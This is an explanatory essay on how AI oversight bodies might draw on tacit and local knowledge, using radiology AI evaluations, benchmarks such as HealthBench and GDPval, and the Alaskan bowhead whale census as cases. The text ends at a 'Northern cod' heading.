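# How AI oversight bodies can use knowledge that resists formal codification: lessons from fisheries and wildlife co-management

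## What knowledge resists codification, and what is co-management?

Uncodified knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into rules, numbers or documents, or cannot fully put into them. A fisher uses it to judge from wind and water where to set a net, and a nurse uses it to notice that a patient looks wrong before any monitor shows a problem. Organisations that supervise other people's work have long had trouble with it, because supervision relies on information that can be recorded.

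An AI oversight body is any public or independent organisation that evaluates AI systems or supervises those who build or deploy them. Examples include a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, a medical regulator that decides whether hospitals may use a diagnostic program, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government. These bodies work largely from test scores and documents, but the engineers who train an AI system and the people who use it all day hold much of the knowledge about how it behaves.

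Fisheries and wildlife agencies faced a version of this problem about fifty years ago. Hunters and fishers who had spent their lives among the animals sometimes disagreed with the agency biologists' counts. In many places the response was co-management, in which a government and resource users share responsibility for managing a resource. The useful questions for AI oversight are whether the users' knowledge then changed any decisions, and who had the final word when it conflicted with measurement.

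### Tacit knowledge and practical skill

Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses in practice but cannot fully state. The term comes from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example was riding a bicycle. Cyclists can stay upright without being able to say how, even if their theory of balance is wrong.

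Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular adjustments to do so. Polanyi calls attending to the whole "focal" knowing and relying on the parts "subsidiary" knowing. He holds that nobody can know the same part in both ways at once, so a rider who concentrated entirely on the muscles could not ride.

Polanyi accepts that filming a cyclist and listing the movements would identify some of them and help in training, but he argues that a learner who has practised every movement separately still has to discover the knack of putting them together. He also argues that people can teach a skill without being able to put it into words, because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to get from the instruction to the act and, in doing so, discovers what the teacher could not say.

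Recognition works the same way as cycling, and it matters more to an overseer. Almost any description of a friend's face also fits millions of strangers. In Polanyi's day, British police had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but still used the result as only one clue among others. Medical students who have learned a disease's symptoms from a textbook still have to learn to identify the disease by examining patients.

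The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of why grand government plans fail, ties this sort of skill to particular places. He uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical ability people acquire by responding to surroundings that keep changing. His clearest example is the harbour pilot. After crossing an ocean, a captain hands the ship to a local pilot who knows the port's currents, shifting sandbars, unmarked reefs and traffic. Much of that knowledge would be useless in the next port. Captains, harbourmasters and marine insurers, who all have money at stake, have agreed in advance that the pilot's local knowledge prevails over the general rules of navigation in the harbour.

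Scott judges all *mētis* by practical success. That test is easy to apply to bringing a ship to its berth, but it gives less guidance where success is slow to show, as with an animal population that rises and falls over decades.

Scott also argues that formal systems depend on informal skill that goes unrecognised. Trade unions exploit this in the work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow every regulation and the work slows to a crawl. During a long dispute at the equipment maker Caterpillar, workers went back to the engineers' procedures and dropped the faster ones they had devised themselves, knowing this would hurt the company. An overseer who reads only the procedures will therefore misjudge how the work gets done. But Scott adds that local knowledge is partisan. An insurer can think in accident rates, while a sailor cares passionately about the voyage he is on. Having a stake in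 the outcome makes people observant, but it also gives them reasons to argue for a particular result.

### Know-how, know-what and the benchmark

Know-what is a fact or answer that someone can write down, while know-how is skill exercised in a situation. When a radiologist reports that a lump is malignant, the report is know-what. The radiologist's practised way of examining the image and weighing it against everything else about the patient is know-how. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), a field study of a hospital radiology department, uses this distinction to examine how people measure AI.

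An AI evaluation is any organised attempt to find out what a system can do or tends to do. Experts may probe the system by hand or watch people use it at work. The most common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Many benchmarks give each task a ground truth label, which is the answer that counts as correct when someone calculates a system's accuracy.

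Developers of the image-reading tools that Lebovitz and colleagues studied train the model on some labelled images, then test it on the rest by comparing its outputs with the labels. They often summarise the result as an "area under the curve", or AUC, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The makers of one lung cancer detector reported an AUC of 0.944. This means that, given a random scan labelled "cancer" and a random scan without that label, the model will give the first a higher score about 94 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing.

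That arithmetic doesn't test the labels. Sometimes they hardly need testing because a computer can check the answer directly, for example by running tests on a piece of software. In other fields, the label is a person's judgement. Radiologists estimate a child's skeletal age by comparing a hand x-ray with the pictures in a medical atlas. They disagree with one another and even with their own earlier readings, so a model can score well by matching an unreliable answer.

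Machine learning solves only part of the problem of tacit knowledge. Older "expert systems" needed specialists to state their rules, which the specialists could not do. Modern models infer the link between input and output from examples without anyone stating the rules, and they pick up patterns that no one has ever written down. But this is not much help to an overseer, who cannot read those patterns off a model's internal numbers. The tools in the hospital study had also learned only from the experts' answers, not from the practices that produced them.

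### Three cases that look alike

People call three kinds of knowledge "tacit": knowledge nobody has written down yet, knowledge that loses something when written down, and knowledge that exists only in practice or in relationships. Each needs a different remedy. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins explains that they are easy to confuse because they feel the same to a learner, who in every case has to spend time with somebody who knows. Collins admits that he mixed them together for decades.

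A good deal of knowledge could be written down but isn't, because somebody is keeping it secret or because an expert doesn't realise that a newcomer needs to hear it. Much of what the laser builders had to learn in person was of this kind. An oversight body can get such knowledge by asking for it. Open interviews, free-text incident reports and long visits are more likely to work than a fixed questionnaire, because whoever drafts the questions doesn't know what is missing either. Where the cause is secrecy, the body also needs a power to demand documents or a way to protect people who talk.

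Other knowledge can be written down, but only with some loss. The economists Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, argue that a body of knowledge is rarely codified without losing some of its original character, and they reject the assumption that codification is always progress. Scott gives the example of a legend in which a Native American adviser told the first English settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. The rule works in different places because it adjusts to the local spring. Scott suspects that it was already an abridgement, since experienced planters watched a whole sequence of signs, from the skunk cabbage to the first mayflies, and a prudent one might wait if the signs disagreed. A fixed almanac date, such as "plant after May 20," loses far more. The date is wrong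 for the hills and inland, and it is probably too late, which wastes growing time, because no publisher wants to be blamed for a frost.

The almanac can still reach thousands of farms, and a stranger can use it. An oversight body should write this sort of knowledge down too, and record what the writing left out: the conditions under which the rule holds, who supplied it, and how to reach that person when the signs disagree. For an AI tool's safety score, it could print the practitioners' reservations beside the number. Bodily skill is another example of this sort of knowledge. Collins thinks science can in principle explain how a cyclist balances, but reading the explanation does not teach anyone to ride.

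Another kind of knowledge comes only from taking part in the life of a group. Collins calls it collective tacit knowledge and sees no way, on current understanding, to make it explicit. In his example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins does not predict that this will always be so, and language models have since absorbed a surprising amount of social convention from text. Still, deciding what is acceptable is a large part of what oversight bodies are for. They cannot extract this knowledge from the people who hold it, but they can watch those people use it or bring them in to judge particular cases. Outsiders will find such judgements hard to check, and the oversight body loses the knowledge when the person leaves.

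Collins insists that the kinds usually occur together. For example, a nurse may distrust an AI alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She may know that it misfires after a certain routine procedure, something nobody has ever asked her about. She may be able to describe, roughly, the patients it misjudges. She may also share with her colleagues a sense of how many false alarms staff will tolerate before they stop responding. A single feedback form would record the misfiring and perhaps some of the rest.

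### Local and Indigenous knowledge

Local knowledge is what people learn about a place or activity through long involvement with it. Indigenous knowledge is local knowledge held within an Indigenous people's own institutions and values. Engineers and radiologists have local knowledge too, but theirs is not tied to a people's claim to land and self-government.

Researchers often use the label "traditional ecological knowledge", or TEK, for what Indigenous peoples know about living things and their surroundings. The philosopher Kyle Whyte (2013), in *On the role of traditional ecological knowledge as a collaborative concept*, sorts the competing definitions by what they assume. Some assume TEK is a body of knowledge that scientists can consult like an archive. The botanist Robin Kimmerer, whom Whyte quotes, explains that agencies find this view attractive because TEK and science fill gaps in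 each other. Hunters and fishers build up a long, mostly qualitative record of a single place, whereas scientists tend to take numerical measurements at many places over a short period. Kimmerer herself, though, regards TEK as inseparable from the social and spiritual life around it.

Other Indigenous scholars reject the archive picture outright. For Deborah McGregor, "TEK is something one does," which means taking part, fully and responsibly, in relationships with the rest of creation. If that is right, nobody can use the knowledge elsewhere without also learning the duties that go with it. Whyte gives the example of restoring a native fish. An Indigenous community may see the work as renewing a relationship between the fish and the people of the region, while its neighbours want a certain number of fish for the tourist trade. If the community's observations are used in a plan to reach that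 number, they serve a goal the community never chose.

The core objection to treating such knowledge as data is that the agency has already decided what the data are for. *Inuit Qaujimajatuqangit* (Tester and Irniq, 2008), named after the Inuit term for Inuit knowledge, reports continuing concern in the Canadian Arctic about how far official definitions of this knowledge include Inuit beliefs about the world, and how far they use it merely to manage animals. Inuit have also objected to researchers appropriating it. On Whyte's account, including TEK properly means that the people who live by it take part as equals of the scientists and officials.

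Some scholars distinguish less sharply between traditional ecological knowledge (TEK) and science. *Traditional Ecological Knowledge and Inuit* (1999) concludes that TEK does not differ in quality from other scientific data and should be analyzed by the same rules, though it deserves more careful ethical treatment because it often rests with identifiable individuals. The political scientist Arun Agrawal, also quoted by Whyte, calls the division between indigenous and Western knowledge sterile. This view has some merit. If a hunter reports that sea ice now forms three weeks later than it used to, anyone can and should compare the report with satellite images. But if the hunter also describes a duty to treat animals with respect, that duty can't be checked in the same way, and a transcript that leaves it out changes the meaning of what the hunter said.

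### Co-management

In co-management, officials usually sit with hunters, fishers or their representatives on a board or committee that manages a fishery, a forest or a single species such as caribou. Whyte associates the idea with standards of fairness such as equal representation and voting rights. In practice, the power of resource users ranges from being heard to having almost full control, and under nearly all Canadian agreements a government minister keeps a veto.

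These arrangements spread in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because of conflict over rights. In 1974 a federal court in Washington State ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled Native American tribes to as much as half of the harvestable salmon, and the tribes later managed the fishery jointly with the state. In Canada, Indigenous peoples negotiated modern treaties over land that earlier treaties had not covered. One of these, the Inuvialuit Final Agreement of 1984, set up a wildlife advisory council and led to the first national park that the federal government co-manages with an Indigenous people. All 26 Canadian land claim settlements now provide for co-management of fish and wildlife.

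The other cause was management that had failed or seemed to be failing. Alarm over falling counts of the Beverly and Qamanirjuaq caribou herds in northern Canada led governments and Indigenous hunters to form a joint board in 1982. Agencies also had practical motives, since sharing the work could cut its cost.

Some Indigenous critics dislike the word "management". Whyte reports their view that it already implies a non-Indigenous idea of how people should relate to animals, and that officials who arrive expecting to manage may not listen. McGregor prefers "co-existence". *The Anti-politics of TEK* (2005) challenges the usual case for co-management, which is that adding what hunters know to what biologists know increases the total stock of knowledge and so improves decisions. It criticises most earlier writers for accepting these promised benefits without question and going straight on to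 improving the process.

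## What do AI evaluations miss that practitioners know?

Advocates of co-management usually assume that official measurements miss something people on the ground know. Some of the most detailed evidence of such a gap in AI comes from the radiology department of a major US hospital. In 2019 the department tried five AI tools with high reported accuracy, and none met expectations.

### Five tools in one hospital

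Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months in the department, sitting in on 31 meetings about AI tools and interviewing the managers who were choosing them. The managers were radiologists themselves, and most still read scans every week. The tools were single-task image classifiers, and AI has advanced a lot since. But people still test AI systems against expert labels, and the study examines that method closely enough to show where it fails.

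The managers first compared the developers' AUC scores. They also looked up who had labeled the data, and trusted a tool more if experienced specialists had done it. They then ran pilot studies in their own hospital, with their own radiologists supplying the correct answers.

| Tool | Developers' reported score | Source of developers' labels | Source of hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlining | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three tumour regions | One of four experts, with revisions by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
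| Bone age from a hand x-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a physician's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |
| Chest x-ray triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |

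The pilot results surprised the managers. When they saw the brain tool's outline projected over a scan, one called it "atrocious". The outline included half the scalp and left out important parts of the tumour. The bone age tool often disagreed with the hospital's radiologists.

However, the pilots also relied mainly on radiologists' opinions, so a poor result showed that the tool and the local radiologists disagreed, but not which was right. For the two breast tools, the hospital's labels were weaker than the developers', which were based largely on biopsies. A missed cancer can take a year or more to become apparent, but the hospital's follow-up lasted three months. One manager said that both the mammography model and the radiologist had often been wrong.

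### What the labels left out

A radiologist ordinarily compares a new mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards skipping that step as malpractice. The radiologist also draws on the patient's history, perhaps an ultrasound or MRI scan, and often a colleague's opinion. If the case is still unclear, they can recommend a biopsy or more imaging.

Developers remove most of this when they build a test, first by limiting the evidence. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images, without the clinical details that radiologists consider important. In the research behind the mammography tool, the human readers worked without earlier images so that they and the software would have the same input. One manager said this was "not even close to real practice".

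Developers then ask each reader for one answer from a short list, even if the reader would normally want another scan before answering. When readers disagree, the developers average their answers or have them agree on one. If one radiologist puts a child's skeletal age at ten and another at twelve, the averaged label is eleven, with no record that they differed. A figure like 0.989 looks exact because developers removed the readers' doubt from the data before anyone calculated the figure.

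Doubt is a normal part of a radiologist's work. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that found diagnostic errors in 10 to 20 percent of cases. Radiologists manage this by following good procedure. If a patient sues over a wrong diagnosis, the radiologist can defend themselves by showing that they took the steps the profession expects, without having to prove that the diagnosis was right. The labels used to evaluate AI tools record the diagnosis but not those steps.

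This doesn't show that radiologists' know-how is reliable. One manager wondered whether the department's own opinions were a good way to train or test a machine. The department went on exploring three of the five tools. It kept the brain tool because the existing way of measuring tumours was, in one manager's word, "horrible". It kept the chest tool because that tool only reordered the queue of x-rays, so a false alarm would do little harm and radiologists would still make the diagnosis. For their pilot of the chest tool, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which altered how many cases moved up the queue. Their practical knowledge changed the measurement because they were also running the test.

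Lebovitz and colleagues recommend that human experts keep the final say wherever the underlying science is highly uncertain. Their evidence gives at least as much support to finding a better outcome to measure, because the managers could not tell from radiologists' opinions whether the tool or the radiologist was right.

### What a trial in real use adds

A Swedish breast screening trial had such an outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, AI software decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

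Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, about 1.5 percent of women without cancer had a false alarm. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a limit of 20 percent on how much worse the AI group could do, and the upper end of that range is within it. Because the range includes 1, the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

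By these figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, a long-standing concern with all screening. Somewhat reassuringly, the improvement held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

The trial measured patient outcomes and the combined performance of the software and the radiologists, which label accuracy does not. If a radiologist and an AI tool both miss a tumour, a test built on radiologists' readings counts the case as a success for the tool. In the trial, the same tumour could turn up later as an interval cancer. Because the researchers tested the software and radiologists together, the results also reflected the radiologists' know-how without anyone having to write it down. Testing them together matters because a mediocre tool can help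 radiologists who know when to ignore it, while an accurate one can do harm if radiologists stop looking carefully.

The Swedish result also limits what anyone can conclude from the US hospital. The tools and the way radiologists used them were different, but the 2019 pilots no longer support the claim that image-reading AI generally fails in practice. However, the Swedish trial gives only an average for one screening programme, and almost five years passed between the first enrolment and publication. A radiologist may notice within a week that the software makes mistakes on a particular kind of patient.

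### Benchmarks and deployment

Few AI systems go through a randomised trial, and most buyers have benchmark scores instead. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue that these scores reveal little about what will happen when an organisation deploys a system, mainly because people differ in how they phrase questions, interpret answers and fit a tool into their work. Waters calls this variation "user entropy". Benchmark designers treat it as noise and try to remove it, although it can determine whether a deployment succeeds. A model's answers to the same prompt also vary, so the two sources of variation compound each other.

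Schwartz and Waters give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", meaning the model makes things up 11 percent of the time. A manager cannot tell from this figure which tasks or users it covers, or whether staff would notice the errors. A correct answer can also take so long to check that it saves no time. Schwartz and Waters cite a workplace study in which employees with generative AI juggled more tasks and worked more intensely, though managers might have assumed a gain in productivity.

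Part of the paper proposes a forum, based at Virginia State University, that would have large panels of people try commercial AI systems on realistic tasks and describe how they used them, adapted them or gave up. The forum would then turn these accounts into published indicators. This would capture much more than a fixed set of prompts, but a panel member working through a substitute task does not have a nurse's knowledge of her own ward, and an indicator is another summary that loses detail. The paper also likens current AI testing to clinical trials, and contrasts such trials with tracking what happens in everyday use. The Swedish researchers, however, ran a trial inside a working screening programme, so evaluators can sometimes have both control and realism.

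### Letting users shape the test

Another approach is participatory benchmarking, in which the people who use a system help to evaluate it. In *It Doesn't Know Anything About my Work*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Watkins, Moss and colleagues built users' knowledge of their own work into the evaluation of an AI assistant already deployed in manufacturing. They found that this made the assessment more nuanced, reflected more accurately how the assistant functioned in practice, and helped them improve it.

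In *QA-TOOLBOX*, Manuvinakurike, Watkins and colleagues (2024) studied AI guidance for manufacturing technicians. They found the task complex because a model has to understand both the written procedure and the order in which actions and objects come up. A technician in the middle of a job is well placed to notice that an answer belongs to a different step, an error that a general knowledge test would not pick up.

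The benefits that Watkins and colleagues report concern the quality of the assessment, not whether users can change the system. A project at the toy maker LEGO shows how limited users' influence can be. As *Participatory AI* (2025) recounts, quality inspectors helped design an AI aid for measuring bricks. They rejected the augmented-reality glasses that researchers had proposed and steered the design towards a display in the table surface. A later prototype needed only a phone camera on a stand. But the researchers alone chose the AI methods, and nobody followed up in the long term.

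Users who contribute to evaluations need not be employees. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) worked with civil-society organisations and communities on a method for evaluating health chatbots against people's everyday needs and cultural practices.

### Can experts' judgement be codified after all?

The labels in the hospital study were crude, and a developer could fairly argue that better labels would close the gap. Many benchmarks now use rubrics, which are lists of specific things a good answer should or should not contain. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might award points for advising emergency care and deduct them for false reassurance. A grader, usually another AI model, checks the answer against each item and calculates a score.

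OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known medical example. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria. These criteria capture far more of a doctor's judgement than a label of "malignant" or "benign" can. The AI grader also seems adequate, since The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

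AI systems now beat doctors on some of these tests. HealthBench Professional, a successor, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, in results from April 2026, a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 59.0 and physicians scored 43.7. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* notes that the physicians had unlimited time and internet access. However, OpenAI built both the test and the winning model. It is also rather odd that doctors scored so low on criteria that other doctors wrote. The AI's answers may simply be better, or a written checklist may reward thoroughness on paper, which is only part of what makes a doctor good.

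Newer medical benchmarks come closer to daily practice. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases from real clinical practice, each with 30 criteria. It also notes that HealthBench does not cover guidelines specific to China. *InclusionMed* (2026) summarises PhysicianBench, which has AI agents carry out 100 tasks in electronic health records and then checks the records.

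OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals ranked an AI's work against a human expert's without being told which was which. The main result comes from these rankings rather than a rubric. A grader can recognise the better legal brief without being able to state a rule for it, so the method uses tacit judgement without codifying it.

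The best model in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert 47.6 percent of the time. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 percent by December 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on its own version of the test, but it rates models relative to one another, so it doesn't provide a newer comparison with human experts.

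GDPval's graders agreed only 71 percent of the time. When a second group of experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's work in about 23 percent of their ratings. Some of this is no doubt carelessness, but some must be real disagreement about what good work looks like.

Rubric designers tend to remove disagreement among experts. *FinProBench* (2026) describes an attempt to turn the tacit skills in real financial documents into rubric criteria. Breaking complex tasks into single facts would have produced rubrics of more than 1,000 items, so its designers kept them to a median of 43. They also sent rubrics back for rewriting if different evaluators applied them inconsistently. The guidelines in *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, put objective criteria first and make unavoidable subjective preferences optional. Both rules make sense for anyone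 who wants a repeatable score, but a regulator would also want to know if experienced bankers disagree about whether a loan is too risky, and the rubric will not show that.

Experts' criteria are still worth having. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a test in which AI judges became about 27 percent more accurate when they used criteria written by experts instead of by an AI model. The survey calls the cost of expert rubrics severe. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) suggests a good way to spend the money. Professionals wrote each of this benchmark's tasks from a workflow in which leading AI models had already failed them, so the test starts from practitioners' experience of what goes wrong.

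Models also learn skills that nobody has put into a rubric, so tacit knowledge is not entirely beyond AI's reach. One radiologist in the US hospital said that the mammography tool made much more use of image texture than radiologists could. GDPval is further evidence, since models learned to produce good slide decks and nursing care plans even though no one has written down everything that makes them look professional.

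Current tests still leave out much of what practitioners know about their own workplace. Patwardhan and colleagues state that tasks involving extensive tacit knowledge, or communication between people, are outside GDPval's scope. Their prompts also supplied the full context. When they cut the prompts to an average of 42 percent of their original length, omitting details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. Later models are probably better at filling such gaps, but at work somebody still has to decide what the task is. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may need to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief would help.

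*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) proposes that benchmark designers state what activity and setting they tested, what the AI had to produce, and what they checked. From these details, a hospital could at least see how far a test differs from its own wards, but not what its nurses have learned about the sepsis alarm. An AI agent that spent months with a ward's records and staff might also learn much of what the nurses know, but its skill would then depend on that ward, and an evaluator would have to test it there.

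## When has local knowledge corrected official counts, and when has it misled?

Local knowledge is most likely to correct an official count when it concerns something the counters could not see and someone can then check. It is least reliable when people judge the size of a whole population from how many animals they happen to meet. The best-known correction involved the bowhead whales of northern Alaska. Newfoundland's cod and Hudson Bay's polar bears are harder cases, because both sides made real observations but drew opposite conclusions.

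### The whales under the ice

Bowhead whales winter in the Bering Sea and migrate in spring past Utqiaġvik, Alaska (formerly Barrow). They follow leads, which are cracks of open water in the sea ice, and crews of Iñupiat, the Indigenous people of northern Alaska, hunt them there. Commercial whalers had killed more than 19,000 bowheads by 1915. In the 1970s the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the treaty body that regulates whaling, began to worry about the remaining whales.

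US government observers camped beside the lead in the springs of 1976 and 1977 and counted 352 and 327 whales. Adjusting for the hours when nobody could keep watch raised the counts to 762 and 715. Tillman, the director of the government's marine mammal laboratory, explains in *Introduction* (1980) that the scientists did not regard these figures as complete estimates, because whales might have passed underwater, far offshore, or before and after the survey. The IWC's scientific committee put the population between 600 and 2,000, with a best estimate of 1,300, which was 7 to 11 percent of the number before commercial whaling. Popular accounts say instead that the IWC acted on an official estimate of fewer than 1,000 whales.

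The hunt was also growing. In 1977 crews landed 29 whales and struck another 82 that got away, some of which probably died. The IWC banned the hunt that June.

The whaling captains said the count was wrong. Government scientists thought the migration stopped when the leads closed, but the captains knew that whales kept travelling under the ice and far from shore. A bowhead can break ice with the top of its skull to breathe. The North Slope Borough Department of Wildlife Management's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice* quotes Harry Brower Sr., a senior captain: "There are a lot of bowheads out there that the scientists aren't counting." A count from the ice edge had the same weakness as the radiologists' labels in the hospital study, because an animal that every observer missed could not show up as an error.

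The hunt resumed before anyone had tested the captains' claim. In December 1977 the IWC agreed to let crews land 12 whales or strike 18 in 1978, whichever came first. According to Tillman, its scientific committee still held that, on biological grounds, there should be no hunt, but accepted that the commission might want to consider subsistence and culture, which were outside the committee's expertise. The hunters' needs therefore influenced this first change in the decision more than their knowledge did.

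The whalers' knowledge later changed the count. They formed the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission, which took over the census from NOAA, the US ocean agency, in 1981. The North Slope Borough, the local government, took it over a year later, according to its wildlife department's *Ice-Based Census*. In 1984 the census team began lowering hydrophones, or underwater microphones, along the edge of the lead. A whale's call reaches each hydrophone at a slightly different time, and the team can use the delays to calculate where the whale is. Observers can see about 4 kilometres, according to the department's *Acoustic Data Collection During the Ice-Based Census*. The hydrophones picked up whales under the ice as far as 20 kilometres from the edge.

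The whalers may deserve credit for the method as well as the claim. The Anchorage Daily News article *Sharing traditional knowledge, Inupiat hunters advance whale science* reports that they recommended that the scientists use hydrophones and aerial surveys. Hunters had long listened for whales by putting a paddle in the water and an ear to the other end.

To correct the count, the team estimates how many whales pass within 4 kilometres and divides that number by the share of all whales that pass within that distance. If 3,000 whales pass within 4 kilometres and the recordings show that these are half of the migration, the total is 6,000. The figures of 762 and 715 had included no such adjustment.

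The IWC accepted the correction, and the hunting limits rose. *Bowhead Whale Quota and Harvest, 1978-1991* lists a limit of 44 strikes a year from 1989, up from the 18 first allowed for 1978. By 2019 the limit was 67. The IWC also considers how many whales the communities need, so the size of the population is only one influence on these limits.

### How much was correction and how much was growth?

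Most of the roughly 17,000 bowhead whales estimated in recent surveys had not been born in 1977, when the estimate was under 1,000. People often compare the two figures as if the whole difference were whales that the captains knew about and the 1977 count missed. NOAA Fisheries' *Bowhead Whale (Balaena mysticetus)* (2024), the agency's formal assessment, makes it possible to separate the 1977 undercount from later population growth.

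| Year | Figure | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 715 | Whales seen, adjusted for hours without a watch |
| 1977 | 1,300 | Scientific committee's best estimate, allowing for missed whales |
| 1978 | 4,765 | Later estimate from the ice-based census |
| 2011 | 16,820 | Ice-based census after 33 more years of growth |

The population grew by about 3.7 percent a year between 1978 and 2011. At that rate, a population of 1,300 whales would have grown by fewer than 50 in a year, so nearly all of the difference between 1,300 and 4,765 comes from better measurement. The increase from 4,765 to 16,820 came from population growth.

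On these figures the total correction was more than threefold, although the borough's wildlife department says the estimates "essentially doubled". Craig George, a biologist who worked on the census for decades, told the Anchorage Daily News that the count went up by 40 to 50 percent. These figures probably compare different things. The modern estimates also allow for whales that observers missed within their range of sight, which is a separate correction from the one for whales under distant ice. A doubling is a fair but imprecise description of what the captains' objection contributed.

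Estimates for individual years are also imprecise, and much less certain than the long-term trend. The census gave 5,762 whales in 1985, 8,917 in 1986 and 5,298 in 1987, but no whale population can rise and fall that fast.

*What Tradition Teaches* reports that the hunters estimated 7,000 whales, and it treats a 1991 survey estimate of 8,000 as confirmation. But the population had grown by 1991. If the hunters gave their figure around the time of the ban, the right comparison is with the 1978 estimate of 4,765, which has a margin of error wide enough to include 7,000. The hunters were right about where the whales were and that the official figure was much too low, but the evidence doesn't show that they knew the total.

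### One claim to test, and a skill to share

"Whales pass under the ice where you can't see them" is know-what. One person can tell it to another, and anyone with the right equipment can check whether it is true. Huntington (2000), in *Using Traditional Ecological Knowledge in Science*, says scientists seldom use traditional ecological knowledge partly because it has to be described in Western scientific terms, but this claim needed hardly any translation.

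Several of the hunters' other claims were equally easy to check. They said the spring migration came in three groups, and aerial photographs showed mostly young whales first, then middle-sized whales, then mature females with their young. Hunters also kept smoke and fumes away from the water because they believed bowheads could smell them. Scientists thought bowheads had no sense of smell until the anatomist Hans Thewissen opened a skull with a hammer and chisel and found the parts of the brain that process odours.

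Working on the ice takes a different kind of knowledge. The observers live for weeks on a sheet of ice that can crack or break away, and they need to know which ridge will make a safe lookout and when to leave it. George credits the captains with teaching the scientists where and when to count and how to stay safe. In 2001 a captain named Warren Matumeak advised the team on ice conditions and safety. In 2025, when the ice forced the observers to move, three captains let them use the trails they had cut for their own crews.

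The population estimate could not have been made without this skill, though the skill doesn't appear as a term in it. The scientists didn't have to turn the skill into rules, because the captains were there every season to use it and to train newcomers. A consultation that only collected the captains' statements in 1977 would have recorded the claim about the ice but left the scientists without the means to test it.

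The case is also unusually favourable, so it is a poor guide to the average. Thewissen (2021), in *Indigenous knowledge in research and management*, ranks the work of whalers and scientists among the world's best examples of using both kinds of knowledge. The borough's web page on hunters' knowledge lists claims that research later confirmed, so readers cannot use it to work out how often hunters are right.

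### The 2025 census

The borough counted bowhead whales again in April and May 2025. *The Towline* (2025), the North Slope Borough Department of Wildlife Management's newsletter for residents, reports the largest raw count on record, more than 1,000 whales above the 1993 and 2011 counts. While the count was still under way, John Citta, the biologist in charge, said the final estimate might be around 20,000 or more, according to KTOO's *Scientists and Inupiaq hunters count bowhead whales*.

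That will remain a guess until the team has used the hydrophone recordings to estimate how many whales passed out of sight. The borough planned a preliminary estimate for autumn 2026 and a submission to the IWC in 2027. North Slope Borough Department of Wildlife Management's *The Towline* (2026), published in August, gave no figure. NOAA Fisheries' *Bowhead Whale* still uses 15,229, an average of two estimates from 2019.

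An aerial survey in the summer of 2025 was less encouraging. *Bowhead and Beluga Distribution and Abundance Aerial Survey Field Report, 2025* (Goetz, Brower and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 332 bowheads, down from 440 in 2019. The borough had called the two counts similar. Heavy ice and changes to the flight lines may explain the drop, and the survey's formal estimate is not due until mid-2027.

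Citta also worries that thinning ice is making the lookout too dangerous to use, and regards aerial surveys as a leading alternative. These rely much less on the captains' skill on the ice, so the captains' role in the count could shrink.

### Northern cod

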